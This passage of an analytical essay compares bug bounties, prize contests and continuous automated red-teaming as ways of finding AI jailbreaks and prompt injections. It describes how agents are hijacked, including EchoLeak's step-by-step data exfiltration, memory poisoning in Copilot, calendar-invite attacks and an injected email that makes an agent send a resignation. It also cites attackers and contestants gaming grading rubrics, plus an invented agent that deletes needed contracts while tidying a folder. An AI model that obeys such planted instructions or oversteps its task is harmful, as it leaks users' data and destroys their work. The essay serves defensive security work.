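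Researchers can also publish an attack instead of entering it in a bounty. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) accepted that the model's restriction on helping with cyberattacks had failed. Anthropic replied that the published examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). A bounty's fixed questions and rubric are meant to settle such disagreements, but they can't settle disputes over attacks that were never entered.

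The rubric can be too strict. In the demonstration, two entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions but didn't have a universal jailbreak, because they used more than one method. A criminal who got the same answers that way would be just as dangerous. The automatic grader also refused to assess about 1% of submissions, though Anthropic found that correcting its errors would have changed only 0.26% of results.

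A rubric can be too generous as well. In the first test, many of the best-scoring participants replaced a harmful question with a harmless one on a similar subject, or got the model to write at such length that it mentioned many of the key facts. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than the filters. It is more reassuring that nobody got the model to answer all ten questions when the rubric sometimes rewarded harmless answers. But participants weren't looking for a real jailbreak while they were exploiting the rubric.

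### Planting flaws on purpose

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes that companies add a bug to their software and pay people to find it. The paper builds on the *Crowdsearch* model, in which people search only if the expected reward covers their costs. A real bug may not exist, so even a skilled searcher may earn nothing. A planted bug certainly exists and can be easy to find, so the same money attracts more people, who may then find real bugs too.

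In one example, two people have search costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. There is a 50% chance that a real bug exists, and if it does, each searcher has a 50% chance of finding it. The company has 0.5 to spend on prizes. If it offers the whole sum for the real bug, each person has a 12% chance of taking part. If it offers about 0.29 for the real bug and 0.21 for a planted bug that every searcher will find, that chance rises to 22%. The probability that somebody finds the real bug, if it exists, rises from about 12% to 21%.

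One planted bug is enough in this model, because money spent on the easiest bug attracts the most people. The method helps most when the company values real bugs highly, believes they probably exist or has little to spend. But the model assumes that anyone who searches will look for every bug, while a real participant could find the easy one, collect the money and leave.

The company also has to convince people that it didn't invent the planted bug after the contest. It could publish a cryptographic commitment beforehand, which is a sealed record that it can't later alter, and open it at the end. A zero-knowledge proof would show from the start that the bug exists without revealing where it is, but such proofs are difficult even for ordinary software.

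### Could planted flaws measure effort?

Gersbach and colleagues suggest that planted bugs could also show how many people are taking part and how far they have searched. This would help with the main weakness of an unclaimed prize, that the company doesn't know *q*. However, the planted bug that best attracts participants is so easy that everyone finds it, so it would show how many people took part but not whether any of them could find a difficult jailbreak.

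To measure serious effort, the company would need planted flaws about as hard to find as the real one it fears. Suppose it plants *m* of them and participants find *k*. A simple estimate of the chance that they would also find a real flaw of the same difficulty is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 2). With ten planted flaws and the same starting belief of 90%, silence about a real jailbreak would have these effects:

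| Planted flaws found | Estimated chance of finding a similar real flaw | Probability that a real jailbreak exists, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 17% | 0.88 |
| 8 of 10 | 75% | 0.69 |
| 10 of 10 | 92% | 0.43 |

Even a perfect score leaves considerable doubt, partly because ten planted flaws are a small sample. The bigger problem is deciding how well to hide them, because a company can't know how hard an undiscovered jailbreak would be to find. Its staff will also tend to plant the kinds of flaw they already understand.

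The programming mistake in Anthropic's first test was in effect a flaw planted by accident. Only one report from the 183 active participants relied on it to answer all ten questions. This shows that at least one participant was searching well enough to benefit from the mistake, but it also suggests a low *q*. However, Anthropic may have corrected the mistake soon afterwards, leaving later participants no chance to use it.

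Planting a jailbreak for weapons questions in a public product would be reckless. It would be safer to use a private test copy and have the filters protect harmless invented secrets. Anthropic could also use old flaws by secretly giving some participants the earlier filters, in which people have already found four universal jailbreaks, and giving the rest the newest ones. If neither group found anything, the failure to break the newest filters would mean little. If the first group quickly found several jailbreaks and the second found none, that would be good evidence of improvement. Anthropic would have to exclude people who already knew the old jailbreaks, and some participants would be testing filters it no longer uses.

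## Testing between releases: standing programmes, repeated contests and automated attackers

A repaired system can become vulnerable again when it changes. The company may release a new model, connect an agent to another tool or rewrite its instructions, and any of these can create a weakness that earlier testers could not have found. Three measures describe how well a testing arrangement keeps up with such changes: the share of time a system is under test, the delay between a change and its first test, and whether attackers adapt to the current defence.

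Suppose a company relies on one three-week contest each quarter. Its system is tested for three weeks in 13, or about 23% of the time. A model released just after a contest closes goes untested for ten weeks. If release dates are random, a model has a 10/13 chance of coming out between contests, in which case it waits five weeks on average, so the average wait across all releases is about 3.8 weeks. In general, a gap of *g* weeks in a cycle of *T* weeks gives an average wait of *g*²/(2*T*) weeks.

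Shorter, more frequent contests reduce the wait. Three one-week contests, evenly spaced through the quarter, would also cover 23% of the weeks, but the average wait would fall to 1.3 weeks and the longest to 3.3. However, some attacks take longer than a week to develop. The one bounty participant who broke Anthropic's exchange classifier reported 100 hours of work.

A bug bounty can stay open all year, which on paper gives it a perfect score on the first measure, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone is looking in a particular week. Suppose, with invented figures, that serious attempts arrive at random, on average one every two weeks. The chance of no attempt in a given week is *e*⁻⁰·⁵, or about 61%. The chance of none in the four weeks after a release is *e*⁻², or about 14%. The ongoing universal-jailbreak programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI have the same weakness.

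Real attempts don't arrive so evenly, because a well-known new product attracts attention. OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Within days, social media users were sharing successful prompt injections, including one that hid "copy to clipboard" actions in a web page's buttons (Fortune, 2025). A small update to an old product doesn't attract the same attention, even if it changes the agent's behaviour just as much.

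### How an automated attacker works

Software can start testing a new version as soon as it exists and continue every night. In automated red-teaming, one model attacks another in a loop. In the invented example of the agent that summarises hotel reviews, the attacker tries to make the summary end with the word "marmalade".

1. The attacking model writes a review with an instruction hidden in it.
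2. The target agent reads the review during a simulated task and writes its summary.
3. A judge scores the result. A program can check for the word, and a language model can estimate how close a failed attempt came.
4. The attacking model receives the score, and often the summary too, and writes a new version.

The loop repeats until an attack works or the budget runs out. If the developer also trains the attacking model on its successes, the model starts the next search with better methods.

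A fixed list of old attacks can run just as often. It would score perfectly on the first two measures but fail the third, because the attacks don't change in response to the defence.

### What OpenAI and Google have reported

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for success and gradually does more of what earned the reward. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and resend the draft several times. Outsiders never see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker gets better feedback than a criminal would.

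In OpenAI's main example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in reports from outsiders.

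After the attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist them, released it to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around it. OpenAI announced this on 22 December, two months after the browser's launch, but didn't give the date of the discovery, so outsiders can't tell whether the repair took days or weeks. OpenAI expects prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved".

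Google DeepMind (2025) similarly built a system to probe Gemini constantly. It explained in May 2025 that searching for indirect injections by hand was slow, especially as models changed quickly. According to Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, one of its automated attacks sees only the target's text, not the probabilities behind it. This makes the test closer to what an outsider could do.

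*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four sources of new attacks on Google's office products: human red teams, automated red teams, the company's AI bug bounty and public reports. Staff reproduce each finding, check for duplicates and assign it to someone. They then generate variations on it, and Google uses these to retrain its defences, which it tests on examples held back from training.

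Google can make some repairs quickly by changing a setting to block a pattern of text, restrict which tools an agent may use in sequence, or require the user's confirmation. Gavish writes that these "point fixes" take effect sooner than retraining a model, though he gives no times for either. A point fix may stop only the attack that prompted it, so Google also needs to retrain the model. It measures how much a new defence helps by running simulated attacks with the defence switched on and then off.

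Google also invites outside researchers to live events where they attack features before release. Ordinary bounties and contests on released products cannot provide outside testing this early.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The best evidence for the importance of adaptation comes from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used four methods:

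- Gradient attacks calculate how changing each part of the input would affect the model's output. They require access to the model's internals, and the researchers consider them unreliable for language models.
- Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model as it goes. For each test case, the attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts, and it started with a description of the defence from the original paper.
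- Search keeps a pool of promising attacks and asks a language model to improve them, eight new versions at a time. A second model scores each attempt from 1 to 10, because a bare pass or fail would reduce the process to random guessing. Each search had up to 800 attempts.
- People wrote attacks by hand in a prize competition.

Seven of the defences protect agents from indirect injection and work with different underlying models. The researchers tested these seven on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack in this table is the benchmark's standard message.

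| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off text with special symbols | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% |
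| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a harmless task and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a company that ran it every day would have reported a 0% success rate each time. Yet a search could break the model in three-quarters of the scenarios. When the search succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini, it typically needed about 58 attempts.

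The other five defences did no better:

- RPO adds a protective instruction chosen by an optimisation program. Reinforcement learning defeated it 98% of the time, and gradient attacks 96%.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on earlier attacks. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against the first two. Search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which had a reported rate of 2% against fixed attacks.
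- Data Sentinel checks whether a model that reads the suspicious text can still repeat a secret word. The attack passed this check and redirected the model to a different task, which it did with over 80% accuracy.

The underlying model often mattered more than the defence. Undefended GPT-5 Mini resisted the search better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with six of the seven defences. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but didn't test this.

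PIGuard looks like the best of the filters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% with no defence. The test was harder on filters than many real attacks would be, because the search had access to each filter's score for how likely the text was to be malicious.

The researchers left out systems that plan all of an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, so these results don't show that every defence fails. They excluded these systems because injections can't succeed in most of the chosen scenarios once the plan is fixed. Such systems suit only some tasks, since many agents have to read something before they can decide what to do.

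Automated attackers can also learn to exploit the judge's scoring. In one test, the attacker found that repeating a phrase many times made the target model likely to echo it, which raised the score but revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for such tricks, but a company that runs millions of attempts could check only a sample of the successful ones.

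### People against programs

More than 500 people took part in the study's prize competition, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The top seven participants won between $250 and $8,000 each. As in HackAPrompt 2.0, the shortest successful attack on each challenge also won a prize, in this case $200. Each successful attack scored 5,000 points minus one point for each token used.

The organisers hid the models' names and didn't say which challenges had a defence, but participants still made 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. The defences had no consistent effect on attack success rates. With Spotlighting, the rate against Grok 4 fell from 10.9% to 2.7%, but the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. The rise may be due to differences in who attempted each challenge or to participants reusing attacks that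 had worked elsewhere.

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the search program on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). However, this compares up to several hundred people with a single run of the program. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success in every scenario, three runs would break 97% of them. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the failures are likely to be concentrated in the hardest scenarios.

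Individual results were much closer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People also chose how much effort to put into each scenario, so even this comparison is rough.

Participants also had a harder goal than the search. They earned points only if the agent completed both the user's task and the injected one, while the search needed only the injected task. For the main results, the researchers judged human and search attacks alike by the injected task alone, but participants had still been trying to get both tasks completed. Someone whose attack hijacked the agent but ruined the user's task would have spent further attempts fixing it, and some may have rejected approaches that would have suited the easier goal.

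The people had this handicap, so it can't explain their lead, and they might have needed fewer attempts under the program's rules. The success rates for individual challenges use the stricter standard, so they aren't comparable with the program's rates. The stricter standard is also closer to what a careful criminal would want, since a user whose request goes unanswered is more likely to notice that something is wrong.

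The 2025 result is a poor guide to what automated attackers can do now, because GPT-Red has since far outperformed people in OpenAI's own test.

### Contests that come round again

Repeating a contest extends testing over more of the year without changing how the contest pays. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, whose first round found working attacks against every model, became a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August. If the summer rounds lasted three weeks each, as the first round did, they would have covered about nine of the season's 13 weeks. The larger IPI Black contest followed in October.

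Public results arrive more slowly. The first round ran in late 2025, but Dziemian didn't announce its findings until 18 March 2026. Sponsors may have received the attacks sooner, but everyone else got rates for models that were already several months old.

Gray Swan also runs a weekly challenge called the Proving Ground. In August 2025, the company released four new target behaviours every Wednesday. Participants earned ten points for each break, and recognition for being first or for taking part many weeks in a row. They could use AI tools to write attacks but had to submit each one by hand. Gray Swan presented the challenge as practice for its cash contests and a way to attract employers.

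The Proving Ground nominally runs all year, but recognition may not attract much effort, since the bug hunters Akgul and colleagues surveyed ranked reputation among their least important motives. A streak also rewards people for attempting a challenge, even if they fail. The models are anonymous and Gray Swan chooses them, so a company can't count on the weekly participants to test a version it has just released.

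### How Reflection combined its tests

Reflection used several of these methods on Beam, and its report helps show what each can add. The method that took the least effort was the fixed message, which succeeded against Beam 3.1% of the time. On a second set of tasks, it succeeded 3.6% of the time, and Reflection cut that rate to zero with a short policy telling agents to ignore such instructions.

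The choice of tasks affected some models far more than Beam. Muse Glimmer, Meta's open-weight model, had a rate of 3.0% on the first set, almost the same as Beam's, but 17.0% on the second. With only the first set, Reflection would have judged the two models about equally resistant.

Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, could adapt. To test indirect injection, it attacked Beam at chosen points in 85 recorded agent tasks. Shade eventually broke Beam in most injection scenarios, but in fewer than half of those on biological and chemical weapons. The injection results come with a warning about comparing models. Gray Swan had trained the attacker used in those tests against Claude models, so it may be better at breaking Claude than Beam, which could partly explain a low success rate against Beam.

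An automated attacker can also make far more attempts than a small team. Reflection's internal testers made just over 2,000 attempts in 96 hours, using 19 families of attack and some automated help. Shade was limited to 200 attempts per scenario, which allowed up to 10,000 on just the 50 scenarios about persuasion and general harmful content. The outside contractors covered subjects that Shade's scenarios did not, such as child safety.

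The zero for Beam with its policy is the weakest of these results. The policy is an instruction in the prompt, like Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which both performed much better against a fixed attack than against a search. Reflection acknowledges that its fixed test doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. Running Shade with the policy on and off and publishing both rates would be more informative.

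Beam is also an open-weight model, so testing before release matters more than it would for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. OpenAI could send a repaired agent to every Atlas user. Reflection can publish a better version of Beam, but it can't replace the copies people have already downloaded or make users keep the policy.

### Can a company rely on its own attacker?

Some evidence supports the objection that automated attackers mostly repeat known tricks. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among their search program's attacks, only familiar ones such as encoding, other languages and fake system logs. Those were enough to break most of the defences, though, and there is little need for a more original attacker when testing a system that can't withstand known methods. OpenAI claims that its Atlas attacker did find new strategies, but it has published too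 few examples for outsiders to judge how new they were.

Gray Swan trained Shade, its automated attacker, partly on techniques from its public contests, so a method that one person invents in a contest can become part of every later automated test. This makes the contests more valuable, but it also makes Shade dependent on them. If fewer people enter, as Gray Swan's chief executive fears, Shade will have fewer new techniques to learn.

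The developer's own assumptions are harder to overcome. Its staff decide what the attacker may control, which actions count as harmful and what the judge will notice. If they all assume that attackers can't plant text in a calendar invitation, neither their red team nor their program will test for that. OpenAI says it was hardening Atlas long before launch, yet outsiders had working injections within days of launch. The internal testers may have missed such attacks, or OpenAI may have known about them and judged the risk acceptable.

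Outside testers reduce this problem. Google adds bounty reports and public disclosures to its own findings, and Reflection hired Gray Swan and two contractors. But a hired firm tests what the client asks it to test, and the organiser of an open contest sets the scenarios. Of these arrangements, only a bounty with a broad scope lets an outsider point out that the company has been defending the wrong thing.

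Outsiders also can't check results that a company keeps to itself. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared what four developers had published about prompt injection for models current in spring 2026. Anthropic gave results for Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings, including how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, in one setting, using known attacks. Meta's figures covered one benchmark, and Google had published no figures for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since released results from GPT-Red for GPT-5.6.

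A single score can leave out most of the risk, because attack success rates can rise steeply with repeated attempts, as they did for Claude Opus 4.5 in the benchmark that The Decoder reported. Figures for effort are even less informative, because they don't measure how well the model resisted attacks. For example, OpenAI's documentation for the original GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers, according to an earlier VentureBeat article.

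Companies have a fair reason to withhold working attacks, especially when they haven't yet fixed the flaws involved, but that reason doesn't apply to most of the figures an outsider would need. A company could publish the dates of each significant change, its first adaptive test and any repair, along with the number of attempts and successes. Government institutes could check these figures against the underlying attacks. Staff at the UK and US institutes co-wrote the Arena paper by Dziemian and colleagues, and both institutes have already received its full set of attacks.

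## What each arrangement misses: one product followed through all three

Imagine a company whose employees use an AI agent that reads their email and files, answers questions about them and remembers each person's preferences. The agent has six weaknesses, all invented:

- A bug in its web interface lets one employee open another's files.
- An instruction hidden in an incoming email works 3% of the time.
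- A universal jailbreak works on the underlying model.
- An attacker can plant text in the agent's stored memory and exploit it several sessions later.
- A model update, released a week after a contest closes, makes the agent obey text in calendar invitations.
- The agent sometimes does harm when nobody is attacking it. Asked to tidy a shared folder, it deletes contracts that the company still needs.

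The company will learn of a weakness through testing only if someone has a reason to look for it, the rules cover it, the finder can demonstrate it, and testing takes place while the weakness exists. Suppose the company runs a bug bounty like those of OpenAI and Microsoft, a three-week prize competition like Gray Swan's first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and a continuous red team of salaried testers with an automated attacker.

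### Attacks on real email assistants

Researchers have found close relatives of the second and fourth weaknesses in commercial products. The best documented is EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Office programs. According to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025), researchers at the startup Aim Security spent about three months taking Copilot apart. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain what happened when the employee later asked Copilot a question:

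1. Microsoft's injection filter had let the email through, because it read like an ordinary business message.
2. Copilot followed the hidden instructions and put confidential data into a web address in its answer. A second filter should have removed outside links but missed one way of writing them.
3. The address belonged to an image, which the application tried to load without waiting for a click.
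4. The application could load images only from approved sites. One of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch pages from anywhere, and its request carried the data to the attacker.

The last two steps are ordinary web security problems, so EchoLeak was partly a model failure and partly a software flaw.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found related problems in May and, according to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, finished the fix that month. Aim's co-founder told Goldman this was very slow, partly because Microsoft needed time to bring in the right teams for an unfamiliar kind of flaw. Microsoft said the attack had not affected any customers.

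Three other cases have dated timelines. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research mode when connected to a user's Gmail. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes researcher Adam Logue's attack on Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* is another researcher's account of five reports he sent Microsoft about its Copilot products.

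| Case | Product | How data could get out | Reported | Repaired | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An image loaded through Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 | Not stated |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | A web address the agent opened | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | Not stated |
| Logue's attack | Microsoft 365 Copilot | A link in a diagram | 15 August 2025 | 26 September 2025 | None |
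| Copirate 365 (main flaw) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | A font loaded by a web preview | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | Paid, amount not stated |

Microsoft took 24 days to confirm Logue's attack and 27 to confirm the main Copirate flaw. The Copirate repair took 20 weeks, so most of that time came after Microsoft had confirmed the flaw. OpenAI repaired ShadowLeak in about seven weeks but, according to Radware, didn't tell the finders until September.

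Logue received nothing because Copilot was outside the bounty's scope. Microsoft may have widened the scope by the time it paid for the Copirate report four months later, or it may have paid under a different programme.

Aim and Radware also had commercial reasons to look. Aim wanted to develop protections against such attacks, and Radware was recruiting testers for a product that protects AI agents. Under Microsoft's February 2026 rules, a critical information leak in Copilot normally earns at most $8,000, which is little for three months' work by several people. Security firms may therefore find some of the hardest weaknesses because they want customers, regardless of the bounty offered.

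The repairs haven't ended the problem. Microsoft dealt with Logue's attack by removing clickable links from diagrams, which blocked one route for stolen data but didn't stop Copilot from following hidden instructions. Embrace The Red, like Dziemian and colleagues, recommends limiting what a hijacked agent can do. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis leaked data from Copilot's enterprise search with an attack that needed only one click from the user. According to The Next Web, this was the firm's second such attack on a Copilot product. In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods, together named ReLeak.

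### The six weaknesses in the invented agent

| Weakness | Bug bounty | Prize competition | Continuous red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access-control bug | Likely to find it | Misses it unless the real web interface is a target | Depends on whether the team tests websites |
| Hidden email instruction | Depends on how often an attack must work | Likely to find it | Likely to find it |
| Universal jailbreak | Depends on scope, and most public programmes exclude it | Likely to find it if it is a target | Depends on who employs the team |
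| Memory manipulation | Depends on scope and hunters' patience | Misses it if each attack lasts one session | Depends on whether tests span sessions |
| Fault from a later update | Depends on whether anyone is looking | Misses it until the next contest | Likely to find it if each update triggers new tests |
| Harm without an attacker | Depends on scope, and is hard to demonstrate | Misses it | Depends on whether the team tests ordinary work |

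The access-control bug suits a bounty best. Microsoft offers up to $20,000 for one under its Copilot rules, and a hunter can prove it with two test accounts. In a contest like the Arena, participants attack an agent in a simulated environment that doesn't include the faulty web interface. An organiser could include it, as contests for conventional software do. The red team will find the bug only if somebody on it knows how to test websites, because an automated attacker that writes emails wouldn't open the page.

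The hidden email instruction falls short of the 50% threshold that OpenAI's safety bounty usually applies to agent hijacking, so a hunter would have to rely on the exception for high-impact attacks that aren't flukes. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that OpenAI also excludes problems that are easy to find or already widely known.

She might not notice the weakness. An attack that works 3% of the time has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.97²⁰). She would need 99 tries for a 95% chance.

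However, a patient attacker can often improve a weak attack. Radware's first attempts on Deep Research failed, later ones worked occasionally, and the final version worked every time in repeated tests. The 50% threshold therefore matters less to someone with time to refine an attack, but she has to do that work before she knows whether she will be paid.

Contests and automated attackers are better suited to finding attacks that rarely succeed. The 3% success rate is close to the average in the Arena, where one success was enough to score. An automated attacker could easily send the same email 200 times, though it would first have to generate that email.

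Neither would necessarily show whether stolen data could leave the company. In EchoLeak, that depended on Copilot's link filter and a Teams web service, and a contest on unprotected models leaves out both. The answer can also vary within a product. Microsoft's rules list 11 settings in which people use Copilot, such as Word, Teams and the phone apps, and Embrace The Red found that the list of approved sites varied with the setting.

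### The jailbreak and the memory attack

An employee could use the universal jailbreak to get dangerous instructions from her company's agent. Microsoft's Copilot bounty typically doesn't pay for an injection that affects only the attacker, or for offensive or inaccurate content. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that Google's programme also excludes answers that violate its content policy. The finder would need a private programme, such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's for biology, whereas a contest organiser can make the jailbreak a target.

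Whether a red team is likely to look for universal jailbreaks depends on who employs it. The model's developer has a strong reason to, because one such jailbreak could affect every customer. A company that only rents the model can't retrain it and has less reason to search. If 1,000 customers each searched for the same jailbreak, most would repeat one another's work.

The memory attack has a real counterpart. In the Copirate demonstration, a user opened a document containing hidden text, asked Copilot for a summary and answered a harmless follow-up question. Copilot then stored an instruction in its long-term memory. When the user typed a password in a later conversation, Copilot leaked it. The only sign when the instruction was stored was a small notice that the memory had changed. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, such changes left no entry in the audit log, so a company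 would have had trouble tracing the leak afterwards.

Microsoft reported the memory flaws as fixed in December 2025. That month OpenAI fixed a similar problem that Radware had found in ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Independent researchers can find these attacks because they have access to the whole product and can spend weeks on one account. The Arena's single-turn format ruled out any attack that needed two conversations.

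An organiser could allow participants to plant text in the first session and score the result in the fifth. But each attempt would take longer, and a participant who failed wouldn't know whether the agent never stored the text or stored it and later ignored it. The organiser could help by giving partial credit when the text enters the agent's memory. An automated attacker has the same problems. If each attempt takes ten sessions, a search of 200 attempts needs 2,000 sessions.

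### The update and the deleted contracts

The contest closed before the faulty update existed, so its participants could not have found the fault. A bounty could also have closed by then. Microsoft's Copilot bounty, for example, ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026 and was open only to participants in a live hacking event. A report outside its scope could still qualify under Microsoft's standard policy.

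When a bounty is open, hunters sometimes test changes quickly. The researcher behind Embrace The Red noticed Copilot's new web preview in September or October 2025 and reported a way to abuse it on 16 October. But he had been attacking Microsoft's assistants since 2023, and a company can't count on having someone like him. An automated attacker can test every version before release, but it can find attacks that use calendar invitations only if its designers let it write them.

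Updates can also remove a weakness before anyone confirms it. One of the attacks on Microsoft's consumer Copilot stopped working a few weeks before the researcher was due to demonstrate it. Microsoft told him it had reproduced the attack a few months earlier but could no longer do so. The 2026 Copilot rules require an attack to work on the latest version, so a hunter could lose a reward if a reviewer is slow.

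The deleted contracts are the hardest to fit into any of the three arrangements. OpenAI's safety bounty might cover a report of the deletion, because *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* says the programme includes agents that exceed their permissions or act without the user's proper understanding or confirmation. Microsoft's Copilot bounty requires a security vulnerability, and deleting files the user had asked the agent to tidy probably wouldn't count.

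Even if the rules allow it, a hunter may be unable to make it happen. Suppose the agent does something this harmful once in 10,000 tasks. She would need to run about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it. A company with 1,000 employees who each give the agent 20 tasks a day would see it about twice a day, so its employees would almost certainly find the problem first. The essay suggests that AI companies mention their bounties in the chatbot, which would at least tell those employees where to report it.

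A contest could offer a prize for harmless requests that go wrong, much as Gray Swan has paid for harmless requests that models refuse. But participants would have a reason to write confusing requests, and judges would have to decide whether the agent or the request was at fault. A red team could give the agent thousands of ordinary tasks and check what it did. This would be useful, but it would be testing the agent's reliability rather than attacking it, and a team hired to think like attackers might never propose it.

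### Which misses could better rules cure?

Many of the misses come from choices a company could change. It could lower the success rate a bounty requires, add the web interface to a contest, or hire someone who tests websites. But a lower threshold means more reports to read, and longer contest scenarios leave time for fewer attempts.

Other misses follow from the arrangement itself. A contest organiser can't invite people to attack a version that is built after the contest ends. Keeping the contest open permanently would solve this, but it would no longer be a prize competition. A company with a bounty can't ensure that anybody will look for flaws in a particular week unless it pays for their time, which amounts to hiring a red team. A red team that takes its instructions from the company tends to share the company's blind spots.

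The best argument for using all three arrangements is that each of these limits can be offset by a different arrangement. Using all three works well for the access-control bug, the email instruction and the faulty update, because at least one arrangement is likely to find each. It works less well for the memory attack, since all three depend on someone having the time and permission to try it, and it helps very little with the deleted contracts.

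### Do all three together close the gaps?

Microsoft and Google have both used several arrangements, and outsiders still found serious weaknesses in their products. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest on email injections was running in January 2025, when Aim reported EchoLeak. But the contest tested particular defences, not Copilot itself, so its participants could not have found the problem with the Teams service.

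Google had a bounty and was continuously testing Gemini when Miggo Security found that a calendar invitation could hijack it. *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attack began when the user asked an ordinary question about her schedule. Gemini then summarised her private meetings in a new calendar event. At many companies, the attacker could read that event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

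These cases can also be read as successes for outside testing, because the finders reported the flaws privately and the companies fixed them. They don't reveal how many other weaknesses the companies' own tests had already caught. But they show that having several arrangements isn't enough if none of them covers the part of the product that contains the flaw.

Suppose each arrangement finds 60% of weaknesses. If their misses were independent, only 6.4% of weaknesses would escape all three (0.4³). Now suppose all three are unable to find the same 20% of weaknesses, and each has an independent 75% chance of finding any other weakness. Each still finds 60% overall, but about 21% of weaknesses now escape all three. Nobody was looking for most of these, so adding a fourth arrangement with the same blind spots would barely help.

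TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes an attack on Manus, an agent that warned its user about malicious instructions in email. Researchers at Salt Labs disguised some code so that Manus ran it while trying to decode it and gave the warning only afterwards. If every tester had made the easy assumption that a warning meant a successful defence, none of them would have reported this.

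### What overlap costs

A company that runs all three also pays more than once for the same discovery. If all three groups find the instruction hidden in the email, the company pays the red team's wages and a share of the prize pool. It may also pay the bounty hunter, or reject the hunter's report as a duplicate.

That saving can discourage hunters. Microsoft's rules exclude kinds of flaw for which the company is already working on a broad defence, and a hunter may have no way of knowing which kinds those are. Suppose, with invented figures, that she expects $4,000 for a valid report, but the red team already knows about 60% of what she is likely to find. Her expected reward falls to $1,600, and she may decide to look elsewhere. Slow repairs make the problem worse, because a flaw that stays open for 20 weeks gives many people time to find it again.

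If a company's engineers can fix five weaknesses a month and its red team already finds eight, a contest that finds another 30 will mainly lengthen the queue of repairs. The contest could still be worthwhile if some of the 30 are more serious than those already waiting.

Overlap does help to estimate the total number of weaknesses when two groups search the same system independently. If the groups find *n*₁ and *n*₂ weaknesses, with *m* in common, the estimate is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. Suppose bounty hunters find 20, the red team finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The red team found 60% of the weaknesses the hunters found, so its 30 are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 50. Together the groups have found 38, leaving about 12 undiscovered.

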